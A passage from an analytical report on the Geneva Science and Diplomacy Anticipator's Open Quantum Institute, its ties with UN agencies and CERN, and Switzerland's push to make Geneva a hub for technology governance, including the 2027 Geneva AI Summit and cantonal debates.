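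"Multilateral" normally describes an arrangement among states, but no state is a member of the Open Quantum Institute. Under its charter, the institute's partners and members are institutions such as universities and companies. The charter mentions countries only as "friends", a looser category for supporters that also includes individual experts and citizens.

The Open Quantum Institute's governance work consists of meetings and reports. In June 2024 more than 70 people discussed encryption, supply chains and the shortage of trained staff at a symposium on quantum diplomacy. GESDA's summary lists needs and risks but no agreement among the participants. The institute then started Quantum Unplugged, a series that introduces diplomats to quantum computing without jargon. According to the institute's *Switching on multilateral anticipation*, eight Latin American and Caribbean missions in Geneva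 took part in May 2025, 40 missions in October and 20 in February 2026.

The institute also publishes an annual report on quantum diplomacy. GESDA says intergovernmental organisations co-signed the 2025 edition, the Open Quantum Institute and GESDA's *Intelligence Report on Quantum Diplomacy in Action 2025-2026* (2025). CERN's catalogue lists only two authors, so the organisations may have endorsed or contributed to the report without being responsible for its text.

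None of this has led to a known rule, technical standard or government commitment. The closest is the charter, which requires participants to follow open-science practice and make the results of their joint work freely available. These are conditions for joining a project, so they don't apply to companies or governments that don't take part.

GESDA could reply that diplomats need to understand quantum computing before they can negotiate about it. That is persuasive, and the fact that 40 missions attended one briefing suggests that diplomats agree. GESDA could also reply that deciding who can use a technology is already a form of governance. That argument is weaker in this case because the companies that own the machines choose what to offer, and the institute can ask them for more but cannot require it.

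The institute describes its progress more modestly than its founders do. It says it "has the potential" to become the first truly multilateral effort to anticipate quantum computing, and that its first step is to work towards a common understanding of the main themes. That description accurately reflects its work, which is education and preparation for governance.

### After December 2026

CERN expected the pilot to lay the foundation for a next phase. With only weeks left, there is no sign of a public decision on who will host the institute in 2027 or pay for it. In July 2026 the institute's account of its history still ended with the pilot. The partners may have an agreement they have not announced, but anyone planning to work with the institute next year can't rely on that.

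A renewal would need new support. UBS promised money for "several years" without naming an end date. Fabiola Gianotti, who brought the institute to CERN while she was director-general, has since left that post. CERN has contributed its name, a place in its IT department and its experience of large international projects, but its launch announcement gives no figure for any CERN funding. If CERN took over the costs after UBS's support ended, that would be much stronger evidence that it considers the institute part of its work.

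If the project closed, universities could still use its research papers and hackathon kit, which are public. But GESDA set out to create an institution, and after three years it has a well-connected project with an uncertain future.

### Ties with the ITU, UNESCO and others

The institute has also become GESDA's main link with the ITU. Its most substantial joint event with the ITU was the October 2025 briefing for 40 missions, which the two organised with the international organisation of French-speaking countries. The institute also helped provide content for a quantum technology day at the ITU's AI for Good summit that July, and an ITU official sat on the panel that judged the use cases' social impact. This practical cooperation between staff has consisted of separate events and tasks rather than a continuing programme.

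The ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, spoke at the 2025 GESDA Summit on a panel about the next steps for quantum technology, according to GESDA's *2025 Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipation Summit Impact Report*. Her presence shows that GESDA can attract the heads of UN agencies, but it did not commit the ITU to a project, and it counts for less than the briefing the ITU helped organise.

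UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, offers GESDA a longer commitment. At the same summit it presented the Global Quantum Initiative, a three-year consultation on how quantum technologies should serve humanity, and GESDA says it is a founding partner. The institute had already joined the steering committee for the International Year of Quantum and opened the year in Geneva with UNESCO's office there. Unlike the institute, UNESCO has member states that can adopt recommendations, so the consultation gives GESDA's ideas a more plausible route to becoming international norms. It is too early to know whether governments will agree on anything.

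GESDA has also worked with UNIDIR. UNIDIR's director told the Security Council about the conference planned for November 2024, so in this case a partner publicly supported GESDA's account.

The tie with the WHO is weaker. Its chief scientist, Sylvie Briand, has spoken at a GESDA Summit, and GESDA named the agency among those examining use cases in 2024. The organisation that joined the antibiotics project was GARDP, which is separate from the WHO. For UNITAR, the UN's training institute, the only known contact is its executive director's appearance at the 2025 summit. GESDA may have a formal agreement with either body, but summit appearances alone are not evidence of one.

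CERN remains GESDA's closest partner. It hosts the Open Quantum Institute and provided the venue for the GESDA Summit each year from 2023 to 2025. It also takes part in Geneva Science Diplomacy Week, a GESDA training programme that regularly introduces people to Geneva's institutions and lets CERN explain its work to them. During the 2025 edition, from 5 to 9 May, the institute helped to host a day at CERN where participants played the Quantum Diplomacy Game. GESDA still has to organise the week, whereas CERN's staff already run the institute.

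## Switzerland's effort to make Geneva a centre for technology governance

When the Federal Council approved GESDA in 2019, it wanted Geneva to be the place where the world works out how to respond to new technology. The foundation is a small part of that effort. Switzerland also pays to keep international organisations in the city, conducts its own diplomacy on digital issues, and has spent three years seeking to host and preparing for a world summit on artificial intelligence, which will take place in Geneva in June 2027.

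### Federal policy and GESDA's place in it

In 2020 the Federal Council adopted a digital foreign policy strategy for 2021 to 2024. It was meant to strengthen Geneva's role in international digital governance, according to *Placer Genève comme capitale de la gouvernance numérique*, a committee report to the cantonal parliament (Barbey and Baertschi, 2025). The foreign ministry has a digital division, which Ambassador Benedikt Wechsler headed when the committee met in 2025. The ministry has also had a special representative for science diplomacy, Alexandre Fasel, who was an advocate for GESDA inside the government.

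The largest sums go to Switzerland's work as host state. International Geneva's *Documentation*, a list of official texts, includes the Federal Council's message to parliament on host-state measures for 2026 to 2029 and an announcement of a quarter of a billion francs for International Geneva, both published on 20 June 2025. If Switzerland spends that money evenly over four years, the CHF 3 million a year that it promised GESDA in 2022 equals about 5% of each year's spending. GESDA is a minor item in federal spending on the city, whether or not its grant comes from the same budget.

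GESDA also promotes International Geneva worldwide, which Digital Watch lists as one of the foundation's two new priorities for 2025. GESDA organised major activities in 16 countries, half of them in Asia and the Middle East, and presented its Public Portal to Anticipation to visitors at the Swiss Pavilion of the World Expo in Osaka. This work helps the host state but adds to the doubts about GESDA's neutrality.

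### The meetings of July 2026

Geneva hosted the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 July 2026. Governments had agreed in the Global Digital Compact to start this UN meeting. It drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister whose department covers communications, spoke for about forty countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which Switzerland chaired that year. He wanted companies and civil society to have a real part in governing AI, and said the UN should set an example in its own practices. He also warned of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions.

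The ITU held its AI for Good summit the same week. Rösti gave an opening address there and promoted the 2027 summit, as ANI's *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026) reported.

Geneva would have had both meetings without GESDA. The General Assembly chose the city for the first Dialogue, and the ITU has its headquarters there.

### The Geneva AI Summit of June 2027

Hosting the 2027 summit is a bigger achievement for Switzerland, because the summit series moves from country to country and Switzerland had to compete for it. The Federal Office of Communications (BAKOM, 2026) explains that there is no formal process for choosing the host, and that the previous, current and next hosts consult one another informally. At the first summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and again in Paris in 2025, Rösti told other governments that Switzerland was interested in hosting.

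The Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025) made the government's intention public on 25 June 2025. Swiss officials then worked closely with India, the next host, and in January 2026 the Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) announced that the funding was secure. In New Delhi that February, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, confirmed the Geneva summit and called the city "the epicentre of multilateralism", according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). GESDA is not known to have taken part in the bid.

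On 12 August 2026 the government set the summit's direction and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of CERN, as its delegate (Federal Council (2026)). The summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities are to use AI for innovation, prosperity and social progress, and to create the conditions for reliable and responsible use, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Gianotti will help to choose the themes, attract high-ranking participants and encourage any initiatives that result from the summit.

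The organisers expect to spend nearly CHF 6 million, about two-thirds of GESDA's basic costs for one year. They will accept sponsors, but the government says sponsors may not influence the summit's strategy, official agenda or political results.

Rösti's first aim for the AI summit is to show AI companies that Switzerland is attractive, and his second is to advance international cooperation, as La Télé's *Rösti veut que le sommet sur l'IA cadre le débat en Suisse* (2026) reported in September. He also said that the most important goal was to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects (Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026)). Switzerland supports only "minimal" regulation that does not hold back innovation. It mainly wants ministers responsible for AI to attend, though it will also invite the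 leaders of countries that hosted earlier summits. Rösti has said that this will make the discussions more concrete, and in August the government also cited the need to save money.

A host that is trying to attract AI companies has an interest in light rules. This weakens the claim that Geneva offers neutral ground, though it hardly disqualifies Switzerland, since Britain, France and India also had industries to promote when they hosted the summit. In autumn 2026 five members of the National Council, the lower house of the Swiss parliament, asked for the summit to produce more than non-binding declarations, La Télé reported.

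Switzerland is still working on its own AI law. *Geneva as a stage* (2026), an interview published by the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), describes a draft that concentrates on the public sector. Private companies would face binding rules only where fundamental rights require them, for example on transparency. The government is preparing voluntary codes with industry for the rest. Rösti has said the summit will not replace this domestic process.

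### GESDA's part

The two-day GESDA Summit opened on 14 October 2026 at Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition centre. Nearly 1,000 people attended, and AI featured throughout the programme. GESDA's chairman, Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, told the opening session that research which used to take years now takes months, weeks or even days. He concluded that people need to set aside time to anticipate what comes next.

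A new network for collaboration on dual-use AI, which has both civilian and military uses, met there for the first time. The network could give GESDA a continuing role in a field that governments find hard to discuss openly, but it has not yet published any results.

GESDA has no known formal role in the 2027 summit. Rösti's department leads the preparations, and Gianotti has overall charge. The economic ministry and the foreign ministry, GESDA's main partner in the federal government, support the work.

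Other organisations have more visible ties to the summit than GESDA. The federal government has created a "Road to Geneva" campaign for preparatory events. These included a September forum in Bern run by digitalswitzerland, an association that promotes the country's digital economy. They also included the Trust Valley Days in Lausanne, a meeting of companies and researchers who work on digital security, according to ICTjournal's *Trust Valley prépare le terrain pour le Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027* (2026) also announced plans for a major side event at the summit. GESDA has announced nothing comparable, and its October meeting is not known to have carried the campaign's label.

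That could still change. Gianotti brought the Open Quantum Institute to CERN, and GESDA lists her as a past speaker at its summits, so she knows the foundation well. For now, GESDA is holding its own AI discussions alongside the official preparations.

### Should Geneva call itself a capital?

Geneva's politicians have disagreed about how large a role the city should claim in technology governance. In early 2025 Joëlle Fiss, a member of the cantonal parliament, proposed a motion asking the cantonal government for a strategy to make Geneva the world capital of digital governance. A committee heard witnesses that spring, and their evidence is the fullest public discussion of what GESDA adds to the city.

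Grégoire Ribordy, who ran the Geneva company ID Quantique, gave GESDA its strongest support. He said that Geneva invests little in quantum technology compared with other cities, but that GESDA and the Open Quantum Institute give it a unique position in governance because they bring everyone in the field to Geneva each year. His company makes quantum communication systems and would benefit from more activity of this kind. He was nevertheless sceptical of the motion. He distrusted large ambitions without the resources to match, and advised the canton to build properly funded events and activities around GESDA.

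Stéphane Decoutère, GESDA's secretary general, wanted the motion to cover science and technology as a whole, which would have matched GESDA's own range of subjects. He suggested that this broader scope could set Geneva apart, since digital tools are changing every science. He told the committee that any strategy should name its projects, its funding and a site, and he mentioned Geneva's Campus Biotech as a possible location. The committee rejected the broader wording by 13 votes to 1, with one abstention.

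Another objection concerned the word "capital". A member of the Swiss People's Party argued that a city gains that status when other countries recognise it, and that a city that claims the title for itself may put them off. His alternative, "centre", lost by nine votes to four. François Baertschi, who wrote the minority report, feared that a strategy covering disinformation and online moderation would turn Geneva into a capital of digital censorship.

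Parliament adopted the motion on 21 November 2025 with "capital", disinformation and moderation still in the text, along with a paragraph that was not in the committee's version. The Grand Conseil de Genève's *Placer Genève comme capitale de la gouvernance numérique* (2025) asks the government to build explicitly on the city's work in quantum technology, and names GESDA and the Open Quantum Institute among the initiatives that could make Geneva's claim legitimate. This is good evidence that local politicians see GESDA as an asset. It is weaker evidence of how foreign governments see it, and their opinion matters more for a host city.

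The cantonal government replied on 12 August 2026, the same day the federal government appointed Gianotti. It preferred what it called a pragmatic approach, and would build on existing work to strengthen Geneva as one of the major centres of digital governance. It cited strong international competition and fragmented governance, according to the Conseil d'Etat de Genève's *Communiqué hebdomadaire du Conseil d'Etat* (2026). ICTjournal's *Genève, capitale de la gouvernance numérique?* (2026) reported that the canton was not formally seeking the title of world capital. In its own summary of the reply, the government gave the 2027 summit and AI for Good as examples of what it would support, and did not name GESDA.

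The government's more modest wording is easier to defend. The committee member who disliked the word "capital" lost the vote, but the canton eventually took a position close to his.

### Rivals, fragmentation and cuts

Several cities want the same role. Decoutère told the committee that places such as Dubai have unlimited means, and that no Swiss public body could compete with them without private money. He offered as a model GESDA, which he said had raised CHF 52 million from private sources. When a member asked how this arrangement could last, he replied that nothing is permanent, not even a foundation, and that one can only hope donors will keep giving.

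Competition to host international organisations is political as well as financial. Geneva owes its position largely to decisions that governments made after the two world wars, when European countries and their allies dominated these organisations. *Quelle Genève internationale pour demain ?* (2025), another motion in the cantonal parliament, the Grand Conseil de Genève, notes the rise of the "Global South" and the BRICS countries, some of which may want to host more of the UN's work themselves.

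The AI meetings of 2026 and 2027 are weaker evidence of Geneva's status than they appear, because only AI for Good returns to the city regularly. The world summit will move elsewhere after June, as it did after Britain, South Korea, France and India hosted it. The General Assembly chose New York for the second Global Dialogue, in 2027.

Roland Bouffanais, a professor who co-directs a science diplomacy laboratory in Geneva, told the committee that the ITU, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Labour Organization all study digital technology and AI under separate mandates. All three have their headquarters in Geneva, but that has not been enough to unite their work. Bouffanais wanted a new global agency to bring this work together, and thought Geneva could host it. He said that no agency could work without China. One committee member doubted that the UN needed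 another agency and suggested working with the ITU instead.

The UN's shortage of money threatens the organisations that support Geneva's claim to be a centre for technology governance. In September 2025 António Guterres, the Secretary-General, proposed cutting the UN's regular budget for 2026 by about 15% and its posts by nearly a fifth, and moving some jobs from New York and Geneva to cheaper cities. Those percentages cover the whole regular budget, so they do not show how much Geneva would lose. The cuts concern salaries and offices, which GESDA can do little about. Swiss host-state funding addresses the problem more directly, though one member of the cantonal committee pointed out that Switzerland is cutting its own budget too.

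### Hosting and shaping

As host, Switzerland has some power over what the 2027 summit achieves. It chose the motto and priorities, and Rösti has said he wants to use the summit to give developing countries a larger part in AI and to connect rule-making with science and practical uses. But other governments decide what they will sign, as Switzerland found when it lost the annual briefing it had proposed to the Security Council.

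GESDA can supply a host with ideas and speakers, but only if the host asks for them. For the AI summit, the request would have to come from Rösti's department, which has so far turned to Gianotti and to business groups.

Without GESDA, Geneva would still have the ITU, AI for Good, the first Global Dialogue and the 2027 summit. No organisation is known to have moved to Geneva, or stayed there, because of the foundation. However, the city would probably lack the Open Quantum Institute, and would have no large annual meeting where diplomats hear about brain technology, synthetic biology and quantum computing together, years before most of them have to negotiate on these subjects.

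That loss would matter most in quantum technology. Ribordy told the committee that Geneva had little competition in governing it for now, whereas many governments and cities are already competing to lead on AI. But he said the G7 countries were considering an observatory for quantum security, and suggested that Geneva look into the idea for itself.
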